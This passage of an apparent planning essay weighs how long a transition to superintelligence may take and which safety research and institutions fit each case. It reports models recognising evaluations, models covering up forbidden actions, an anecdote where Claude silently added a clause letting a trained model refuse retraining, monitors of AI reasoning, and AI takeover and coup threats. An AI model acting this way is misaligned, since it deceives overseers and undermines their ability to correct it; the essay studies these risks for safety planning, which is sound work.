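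Finding software improvements also takes experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour if labour and compute for experiments matter equally. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises the figure to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. So a company could speed up its researchers tenfold and see its AI improve only twice as fast. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

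Cotra thinks the process could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But the square-root assumption used to infer a tenfold speed-up of researchers also makes endless acceleration less likely. It sets the elasticity of substitution to exactly 1 and labour's share to one half. Under Whitfill and Wu's condition, software alone then keeps accelerating only if r exceeds 2, and every central estimate in the previous section's table is below that. Growing compute could still carry progress further, and a temporary burst might be enough to reach superintelligence.

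### The overall pace at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining internal benchmark results, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This is measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's overall judgement is that progress on well-specified tasks has sped up by a factor of about two, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

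The choice of data matters more than that interval suggests. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Epoch AI, which maintains the original index, found that the best score had risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024.

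Unreleased models account for part of the difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.) Mowshowitz thinks that reading is untenable once internal models are included, and also reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

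METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. These two conclusions matter most for the length of the transition, but they are the hardest for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR took no payment and could disclose where the redactions affected its findings. Its report is therefore much better evidence than a company's own claims, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on these conclusions.

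Anthropic's own public figure was lower, with its August report saying that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the report had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

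### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) came to a different conclusion, finding no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI had automated some components of the work. *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, quotes the report as saying that AI agents now write most of the company's production code and fix bugs, but that a person must still review code changes before they are submitted.

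Google's leaders described the situation differently. 凤凰网 reports that in the same month, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company's AI development was accelerating and its models had begun to help build their successors. On November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

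The October report and Kavukcuoglu's remark can both be true. AI may do a large part of the work while progress stays on trend, if each advance has become harder and progress would have slowed without AI. The estimate of the transition's length depends on the change in pace, so the October report is better evidence than an interview. Google has a reason to find that its models fall short of a danger threshold, though, and its leaders have a reason to talk up their progress. Brin's claim of acceleration conflicts with the report more directly, and an outside assessment like METR's at Anthropic would help settle the disagreement.

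### How the AI 2027 scenario has fared

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows within months. In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario and found that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of its pace, depending on which measures are included and how they are combined. At 75% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The authors considered their forecast of public concern about AI their biggest error, and they saw no sign that China had consolidated its AI projects as the scenario described.

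Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR's report is right, AI now speeds up progress by about 1.7 times, which puts this part of the story five months ahead of schedule. In their summer grading, AI's contribution to research speed had been well behind the other measures. The change is probably due as much to better information as to faster research, since the earlier grade relied on their guesses about what was happening inside the companies.

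The scenario's most important claim for a planner is that superintelligence comes within months of full automation. Neither grade tests this claim, because the events that could confirm or refute it have not happened. The scenario could be right about the years before full automation and still be badly wrong about the pace afterwards.

### Forecasts of arrival and forecasts of length

Before METR's report, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. Now Lifland, Kokotajlo and their co-authors all expect it in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The most useful published estimates of the transition's length are still Lifland's August estimate of two years from the Automated Coder to superintelligence and Kokotajlo's shorter one.

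Dwarkesh Patel, who has interviewed many of these forecasters, changed position on both questions. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel expects automated research to then produce so much progress in one year that AI would soon match the best experts in every field, by 2030 at the latest. The main reasons are the speed of AI's advance in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and METR's finding. But AI research is harder to check than a proof, because many ideas can be shown to work only in a large and expensive training run. Patel's end point is also less capable AI than the superintelligence meant here, so the full transition would take longer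 than Patel's forecast suggests.

Christiano's recent forecasts are more alarming. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano expects very rapid progress soon, with a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, and wants developers to pause. The danger he forecasts does not require full automation to come first or superintelligence to follow.

Erdil gives a median of 2040 for full automation and a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. These forecasts do not give the odds of a short transition, but Erdil's reasoning bears on its length. Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that research depends heavily on experiments and equipment, so adding automated researchers would speed it up less than the number of researchers suggests. If they are right, the transition could be long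 even if it began soon.

Expert panels tend to ask when the process will start. In October the company Gladstone AI published interviews with researchers, mostly from leading AI companies, and most of those interviewed expected recursive self-improvement to begin within three to twelve months. A start date is almost no help in estimating how long the process will last. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, comes closer because it measures pace in effective compute. The increase in effective compute between two models is how many times more compute a developer would have needed to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt. A panel could use the same unit to forecast progress in each year after full automation.

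| Forecaster | Arrival | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Lifland's median from Automated Coder to superintelligence is two years |
| Patel | AI equal to the best AI researchers within a couple of years | About a year of very fast progress, then expert level in every field |
| Erdil | Full automation around 2040 | Longer if experiments stay scarce |
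| Gladstone AI's interviewees | Self-improvement begins within 3–12 months | — |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | — | Decades for the effects on the economy |

### The case for slow diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, sets out the case in the table's last row. It distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. Adoption is slow for reasons that better AI does not remove. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and processes around them. Hospitals, banks and courts also have to show that a system is safe before they rely on it, and they learn much of what they need to know by using it on a small scale.

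This is a strong argument against expecting the whole economy to change within a year or two of full automation. It is a much weaker argument about transition length, which concerns what AI can do. An AI company doesn't need a regulator's permission to use its own models, and its staff can adopt a new one in a day. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, although a move to more expensive models may explain part of the rise. If the software loop is strong, it can run inside a few companies while hospitals are still testing the previous generation of models.

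Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that intelligence differs from power, and even a very capable system cannot do much harm until people give it access to the world. That lowers the risk in a transition of any length. Slow diffusion could also lengthen the transition if progress comes to depend on new chip factories, or on lessons that AI can learn only through wide use.

### An illustrative distribution

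A planner needs probabilities for the three cases, but no source gives them in that form. The following example shows one way to estimate them, though another reader of the same evidence could reasonably choose different inputs.

Lifland's August forecast for the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence has a median of two years and an 80th percentile of about ten. The transition is only part of that span. If it takes up half, the median becomes one year and the 80th percentile five years, which gives a 50% chance of a short transition, 30% of a medium one and 20% of a long one.

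Lifland's forecast relies heavily on improving research taste, which hardly anyone has measured, so it should not receive all the weight. If scarce compute keeps limiting progress, a transition under a year is unlikely, because a tenfold increase in a developer's chips takes about two and a half years at the current rate and much longer if growth slows. The example uses 10%, 30% and 60% for this case. The bottom row gives two thirds of the weight to Lifland's forecast and one third to the scarce-compute case.

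| View | Weight | Short (under 1 year) | Medium (1–5 years) | Long (over 5 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Lifland's span | 2/3 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Scarce compute | 1/3 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Combined | | 37% | 30% | 33% |

These odds, rounded to 35%, 30% and 35%, are fairly robust to the weights. Equal weights give 30%, 30% and 40%, and a weight of only one fifth on scarce compute gives 42%, 30% and 28%. The assumption about Lifland's span matters just as much. If nearly all of it belonged to the transition, the first row would give the short case about 30% instead of 50%.

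Someone who expects governments to step in should give more probability to the longer cases, and someone convinced that full automation will arrive in 2027 should give more to the short case.

### Observations that should shift the odds

How far an observation should move the estimate depends on how much more likely it is in one case than in another. Suppose some result is three times as likely in a short transition as in a long one, and one and a half times as likely in a medium transition as in a long one. The rounded odds would then become 57% short, 24% medium and 19% long. A single benchmark score will rarely be that informative, but several of the following together could be.

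- Overall pace as models improve. Cotra points out that AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at twice its old rate. If Anthropic's pace stays near two despite much better models, ideas are getting harder quickly and a long transition becomes more likely. A pace of three or four would favour a short one.
- Progress per unit of experimental compute. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments each in August, but the company's compute had also grown. Equal gains from fewer or smaller experiments would show that thinking can replace compute.
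- The quality of AI's research decisions. Agents at OpenAI still do very little high-level planning. If they began to choose projects, and their choices turned out as well as those of the best researchers, the scarce-compute view would lose much of its force.
- The delay between a discovery and a model that uses it. If developers can add improvements without a new training run of several months, an important lower limit on the length of the transition disappears.
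- Agreement between companies. A speed-up that outside evaluators also found at OpenAI and Google DeepMind would be much stronger evidence than one at Anthropic alone.
- Limits on compute. Slower chip production or binding government rules would lengthen the transition. One company's restrictions on one model may do little. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August, other models took up about 85% of the drop in Astra's compute within the workloads it analysed.

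This list omits success on longer tasks because it mainly shows that full automation is getting closer. It is also becoming a less reliable guide. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow. A planner who waits for a clear benchmark result may therefore get it late, and company data on pace and compute would give earlier warning of a short transition.

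## Choosing technical safety research for the time available

Under the illustrative odds, a transition of under a year is about as likely as one of more than five years, so a research director has to prepare for both. Choosing projects for each case requires knowing their lead times, which companies seldom publish. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives one example. In February 2026, the company set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, ways to trick a model past its safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic rewards for finding them. Anthropic finished on October 6, seven and a half months later and almost three months early.

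That was a favourable case, because Anthropic already had a technical route in mind and could compare its results with those of the outsiders. Even so, the project would have finished too late if it had started on the first day of a six-month transition. Companies can also set up much of the monitoring and containment of AI systems within months, although some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026). Research without a known route takes longer, and nobody can say how much longer. Interpretability includes both research with a known route and research without one.

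### Two aims for interpretability

The ambitious aim is a full account of a model's mechanisms, which would identify its parts, what each one represents, and how they combine to produce behaviour. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, gives an example from Anthropic, the company he runs. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its representation of "Dallas" activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin". A full account would explain everything the model does in this way, including behaviour that nobody has thought to test.

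Detection tools are narrower. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that checks a model's internal activity for one signal, such as a sign that the model is giving an answer it represents as false. Researchers can build a probe quickly because they don't need to understand the rest of the model. But it detects only the problem they built it for, and it may stop working on the next model.

Partial understanding of a model may still be useful. Robert Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, if other techniques fill the gaps. That would leave about a fifth of the model's thinking unseen. The unseen part matters a great deal if an AI is concealing a plan that falls within it, but would matter little if faults were spread evenly through the model.

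### How Anthropic's aims changed

In April 2025, Amodei set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also hoped for something like a brain scan that could diagnose even very advanced AI, and said he would bet strongly on having it within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. On these estimates, the scan could come three years or more after the AI it was most needed for.

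Amodei proposed closing the gap with more researchers and with export controls on chips. If the controls gave the United States a lead of one or two years over China, American companies could use part of it to work on interpretability. Much of that work remained. Anthropic had found over 30 million features, combinations of neurons that correspond to recognisable concepts, in a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so the company had found perhaps 3% of them.

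In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help advanced AI go well. They now measure progress on proxy tasks, which are problems in today's models that stand in for problems in future models.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later, on December 3, 2026. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main goal had long been to fully understand neural networks, but that it now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

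Written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what models are doing. Developers catch many problems by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works through a task, but newer models can do more of the work without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Tools that read a model's internal activity would still work on reasoning that never appears in the text.

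Real incidents have also created a demand for investigators. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions their developers had forbidden, and finding the cause often requires working out what the model was "thinking" at the time. Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is going well. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations on models in use, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

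The change of course is smaller than it looks, because Amodei's goal for 2027 was already about detecting problems. Anthropic no longer plans, at least as its main route, to wait for a full account before working on detection. The new schedule also fits the forecasts better. Work that starts in December 2026 and takes 6 to 18 months produces results between June 2027 and June 2028. If full automation comes at the end of 2027 and the transition lasts six months, even the slowest of these projects would finish just in time, while a ten-year programme would finish years too late.

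### What the translation tools can do

Anthropic's main translation tool, called a natural language autoencoder, uses two models. The first turns a snapshot of the internal activity of the model being studied into a written description, and the second rebuilds the snapshot from that description alone. Researchers train the pair to make the rebuilt snapshot as close as possible to the original. This favours informative descriptions, because leaving out something important makes the snapshot harder to rebuild.

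According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The model had been answering in Russian for no apparent reason, and auditors traced this to malformed training data. They also looked for signs that the model recognised when it was being tested, because a model that does may behave well only in tests. The tool detected such awareness more than 5% of the time on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned it in writing. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says similar research on an earlier Claude model influenced his team's change of course.

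The margin is small, since the tool also read 4% on ordinary use, where there was no test to detect. Interventions gave better evidence, because the readings moved in the direction researchers had predicted when they strengthened or weakened the model's awareness of being tested, or made the tests more realistic.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of the internal activity produced a description, and that the translating model can invent the thoughts it reports. Training limits such invention, because a purely invented description would not help rebuild the snapshot. But a description can be accurate enough for a good reconstruction and still mislead a human reader about the point that matters.

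Older methods have a similar weakness. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard statistical analysis found brain activity that seemed to track human emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) collect cases in which interpretability methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives. Running a new tool on an untrained network is one such test, and it is quick enough to do even in a short transition.

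### The case for the longer programme

Some researchers think the field is giving up on full understanding too soon. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that knowing a model's mechanisms makes it much easier to find out what the model is doing, and points to progress in isolating simple circuits that faithfully reproduce part of a model's computation. Understanding the mechanisms would be most valuable when an AI might be deceiving its developers, since its behaviour could fit honest and dishonest motives equally well.

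The critic of the pragmatic approach also objects to how it selects research. Interpretability takes more resources than methods that look only at a model's outputs, yet has to beat them on the same measures. Projects therefore survive by winning this comparison, whether or not they teach anyone how the model works. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that the most important breakthroughs are nearly impossible to plan for, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only ideas expected to work within ten years. This is a good reason to keep some long-term research going, but it doesn't help a funder choose which projects to support or make the results arrive sooner.

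Understanding how AI models work has sometimes led to practical benefits. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, lists several cases, including a 2013 method for explaining image classifiers that helped its inventors build a better one. But most of these benefits were gains in AI capabilities, which have drawbacks as well as advantages for a planner worried about a short transition.

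In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the best-known evidence for superposition, in which a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Researchers have long believed that networks do this, and Cammarata helped to establish that view. If they do, anyone who wants a full account of a network must first separate the concepts, usually by training a second network. Cammarata found that in an image model famous for its tangled final layer, ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret, with no change in the model's size or training data. The results were similar in versions that differed in size by a factor of 300.

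Language models also look easier to interpret than they did. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Preliminary audits of the openly available model Qwen3-32B now suggest that roughly nine in ten of the neuron responses examined have one main function, and that only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. If these results hold, researchers can study networks directly, and a full explanation of how they work may be much closer than Anthropic's change of priorities suggests.

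Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company that says in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that it expects the necessary tools to arrive before superintelligent models are in wide use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response by testingthewaters (2026), praises the work but notes that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to those companies' unpublished architectures. It adds that the field's founders wanted to predict behaviour in situations nobody had seen. A label that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not fit it in those situations, and a list of labelled neurons is still far from explaining why a model deceived someone.

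An independent team could check the central claims in months, because the models involved are public. Using the next grant to fund that check is better than funding the long programme as it stood in 2023 or closing it.

### Alignment training

Alignment training is meant to prevent the bad behaviour that interpretability can find. Anthropic trains its models partly on *Claude's Constitution*, a detailed description of the values it wants them to have, and acknowledges that their behaviour might not always match it. Getting these values to generalise is difficult because developers can train a model on only a small sample of situations, and an AI would meet many during the transition that nobody foresaw.

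In *Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tested which kinds of training carry over to new situations. They used older Claude models and fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent has a motive to act against the people it works for. Training a model directly on similar dilemmas improved its test score but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though that training looked nothing like the test. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

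This suggests that teaching a model reasons generalises better than teaching it rehearsed answers. But in December, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, because the first concerns a few methods on older models and the second sums up wider experience. Together they are reasons to do more work on how training generalises, and not to rely on any one method because it did well on one family of tests.

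Developers can add a new alignment training method to their next training run, so it may take effect within months. Learning whether it works in unfamiliar situations takes longer, and they have to check again with each new model. A six-month transition would include only about two model generations. A developer could try a method on the first, find a fault, and correct it on the second, but then have no time to find out whether the correction worked.

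### Serial and parallel research

Parallel research goes faster with more people because they can work on separate parts at the same time. In serial research, each step depends on the result of the one before. Most projects contain both, and the mix determines how much a late increase in funding can achieve.

Suppose a problem needs 100 person-years of work, of which five must be done in sequence and 95 can be done in parallel. With n researchers, it takes 5 + 95/n years. Ten people need 14.5 years, and a hundred need just under six. A thousand still need 5.1 years, so adding the last 900 people saves only about ten months, and no number of researchers can finish in less than five years. If the transition starts in two years and lasts one, a project that begins now will fail however much money it receives later. A small team that had started three years ago could have finished in time if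 enough researchers joined it later.

Interpretability research has advanced in this serial way. Amodei describes how researchers first found meaningful neurons in image models, then discovered that most neurons in language models seemed to mix many concepts, then found a way to separate the concepts, and only then began to trace circuits. Olah (2023) explained in *Interpretability Dreams* that his team was concentrating on superposition to lay a foundation for everything else. A tenfold budget in 2019 would not have produced the circuit-tracing results of 2025 in a few months, because nobody yet knew which problem was blocking progress.

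Cammarata's essay also shows how a serial chain of research can go wrong. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found the circuit that became the first example of superposition, and Cammarata published the reinterpretation seven years later. If the new reading is right, much of the research in between was aimed at a problem that was largely an artefact of old architectures and weak tools. Having a few people recheck the original example might have saved years, while hiring more people to continue the work would not have helped.

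Long serial projects therefore need to start early, even with few people, while parallel work can wait for the money and clearer problems that a visible transition would bring. But early serial work may rest on wrong guesses about future AI. A reasonable compromise is to keep small teams on several different lines of serial research and regularly check the assumptions behind each.

### Foundational theory

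Theoretical researchers study what it would mean for an AI to have a goal, to keep that goal while rewriting itself, or to accept correction from people less capable than it is. A good answer could apply to AI of any design, including superintelligence, which nobody can test in advance. Interpretability tools and training methods don't apply as broadly, because researchers develop them on particular models.

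Theory is also among the most serial kinds of safety research. Researchers can't prove a theorem until they have the right definitions, and finding those may take a few people years of failed attempts. Experiments offer little guidance, so a theorist can go wrong for a long time without noticing. Someone who starts from nothing today has little chance of finishing before a short transition that begins in 2027.

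AI may speed up theoretical safety research more than other safety research, because it has advanced so fast in mathematics. A computer can check a proof, so theorists could give AI a well-posed conjecture and trust the result. But a computer can't check whether a formal definition of "accepting correction" captures what people want from a real system. Theorists who expect a short transition should therefore work on definitions and precise conjectures now, and leave as many of the proofs as possible to AI.

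### AI labour for safety research

Many plans for the transition rely on AI to do most of the safety research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can do the work of 20 million researchers. If so, a company that devoted a tenth of such a workforce to safety would have the equivalent of two million safety researchers. But adding researchers speeds up only the work that can be done in parallel.

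For the rest, the table roughly estimates how many steps of a 40-step programme would fit into transitions of three lengths, under different assumptions about experiments and human review. The steps must be done in sequence, and each takes people six weeks of thinking and six weeks of experiments, so people would need about nine years to finish. The estimates assume that AI thinks 20 times as fast, which cuts the thinking to about two days per step.

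| Who does the work | Weeks per step | Six months | Two years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 12 | 2 | 9 | 43 |
| AI thinks, experiments still take six weeks | 6.3 | 4 | 17 | 83 |
| AI thinks, experiments take one week | 1.3 | 20 | 80 | 400 |
| The same, with two weeks of human review per step | 3.3 | 8 | 32 | 158 |

AI labour only halves the time the programme takes if experiments are slow. If they are fast, AI could finish half the programme in six months and all of it in a year. Adding two weeks of human review to each step would extend the total to two and a half years, and doubling the AI's thinking speed again would then save only about a day per step. With review, the research would cover a fifth of the programme in six months and most of it in two years. Ten years would be enough to finish the programme and start again from different premises several times.

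The inputs are invented, and a large workforce could reduce the number of steps by trying many possible next steps at once, so the pattern is more reliable than the figures. In a short transition, AI can do a lot of parallel work, such as testing models in millions of situations, but it can complete long chains of reasoning only if people accept most of its conclusions without checking them.

Safety research will also compete with capability research for AI labour and for chips to run experiments. Success is easier to measure in capability research, so AI may speed it up more. Safety research could then fall further behind even as it speeds up. A company can offset this by committing in advance to spend a fixed share of its chips on safety research.

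### Why the work is hard to check

Safety results can seldom be verified by a score. An explanation of a model can be plausible but wrong, as Méloux and colleagues discuss for untrained networks. A training method can pass every test because the model recognised that it was being tested. If AI does the research, human reviewers would face far more material than they could read, and an AI with aims of its own may have a reason to let errors through.

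*Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (2026) describes a small-scale example of this. Lundqvist asked Claude Opus 5.5 to help with a training method meant to instil unusual beliefs, including a strong willingness to accept correction, which Lundqvist wanted to hold even in extreme cases. Claude added a clause to the training instructions that allowed a model to decline to carry out changes it found abhorrent. The experiment then measured whether the trained model would consent to objectionable retraining. Consent stayed at zero however much training the model received, although the method worked for the other beliefs.

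When Lundqvist pressed for an explanation, Claude acknowledged that it had added the clause without being asked. This is one researcher's anecdote, and careless copying could explain it as well as reluctance could. Either way, a less persistent researcher would have concluded that the method does not work for this belief, and might have dropped a useful line of safety research. Mistakes like this would be common among two million AI researchers, and those shared by all copies of a model would not average out.

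Before the transition, developers can prepare to check research done by AI systems. At Anthropic, one team planted a fault in a model and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. The same exercise can test AI systems as researchers, because the organisers know what the fault is. Developers can also give the same question to models from different companies, and require AI systems to submit every instruction and dataset along with their conclusions. These preparations take months rather than years, and they determine how much of the AI's later work anyone can use.

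### Greenblatt's plans

The longer a developer can hold off from building more dangerous AI, the more checked research it can do. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) orders strategies by the political will behind them, and less political will leaves less time for safety work. The last column uses the reviewed rate calculated above, 3.3 weeks per step.

| Plan | Who provides the time | Time for safety work | Reviewed steps, out of 40 |
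|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | All, with time to spare |
| B | The US government, by securing a lead | 1–3 years | 16 to all 40 |
| C | The leading company, by using its lead over rivals | 2–9 months | 3–12 |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives little support | No set period, and limited compute | Few or none |

These periods are the time that somebody deliberately makes for safety, not the natural length of the transition. Under Plan A, countries would slow the transition itself and invest heavily in safety throughout. Under Plan C, the company would use its few months to get ready to hand over further safety work to AI. Greenblatt accepts that this handover might be "janky", or hastily put together. The framework also includes a Plan E, which assumes even less will.

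Plan C depends most on the checks described above, since the company has to decide within months whether its AI is trustworthy enough to take over. The team in Plan D can't count on having time for new research, so it needs methods that already work and need few resources to run, such as probes, tests with planted faults, and training data that has generalised well. Outside researchers can develop these now and give them to whichever team ends up in that position. Long interpretability programmes and foundational theory are useful mainly under Plan A and in the longer versions of Plan B, but the parts that must be done in sequence have to begin before anyone knows which plan will apply. "Weighing short transitions against long ones" discusses how far preparations for the short cases also help in the long ones.

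## Building institutions and laws that can act in time

Greenblatt's Plans A and B rely on governments to recognise danger and act on it before the transition is over. Their options during that time depend on the institutions and laws they have already set up. The right ones to set up depend partly on how long the transition lasts, because the main threats change with its length.

### How the threats change with length

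AI takeover is more likely in a short transition. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that the most workable ways to prevent takeover use weaker, already trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones, help train them and protect critical computer systems from them. If AI improves quickly, the newest system may be far more capable than the best trusted one. Officials also have less time to respond to what the monitoring finds.

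A short transition also makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Coups have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part, and advanced AI could do their work. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could make a coup possible. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves, someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems, or a small group could get exclusive access to superhuman skill in weapons development, strategy or hacking. Exclusive access is more likely when progress is fast, because a lead of a few months then gives a much larger advantage.

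One of two Forethought authors estimates that, if the United States dominates AI, its risk of a coup is about 22% if full automation comes by 2027, 10% if it comes by 2035 and 7% if it comes by 2045. These guesses are based on when full automation arrives, not on how long the transition takes. Forethought expects a later arrival to bring a slower transition, but also a world that is better prepared in other ways, so the length of the transition explains only part of the drop in risk.

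In a long transition, people could lose control without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output pays for labour. If AI did most of the work, wages would no longer give people much say over what the economy produces. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens.

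Losing influence in one area makes it harder for people to keep their influence in others. Voters might want laws that protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of that profit lobbying against them. People might stay rich but no longer have a say, or they might be unable to afford land and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. Making each AI do what its designers intend would not prevent any of this, and Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

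*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. That is a large assumption, because people who lose their jobs to AI can still vote to restrict it. But their votes may count for less as governments depend less on their work. The early years of a long transition are therefore the best time to protect human influence, even though the problem will be easier to see later.

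A long transition also gives more people access to AI that could help them make biological weapons, though it leaves more time to build defences. The risk of war may be highest in transitions of medium length. Forethought suggests that in a very fast one, a country might gain a decisive advantage before its rivals thought of going to war, while in a very slow one, countries would have time to negotiate treaties.

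### How long institutions have taken

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. Most of its duties for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. If nobody postpones them again, these duties will start to apply between six and a half and seven and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act.

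The EU spent some of that time adapting its law to technology the drafters had not foreseen. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the EU "scrambled to modify its AI Act to address generative models". The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. That was fairly quick, but the EU was already drafting a law to which it could add them.

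Britain moved faster by setting up a body without passing a law. In April 2023, the government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI. It became the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) that November and published its first test results in May 2024. However, it had no legal power to demand access to models, so it depended on companies to cooperate.

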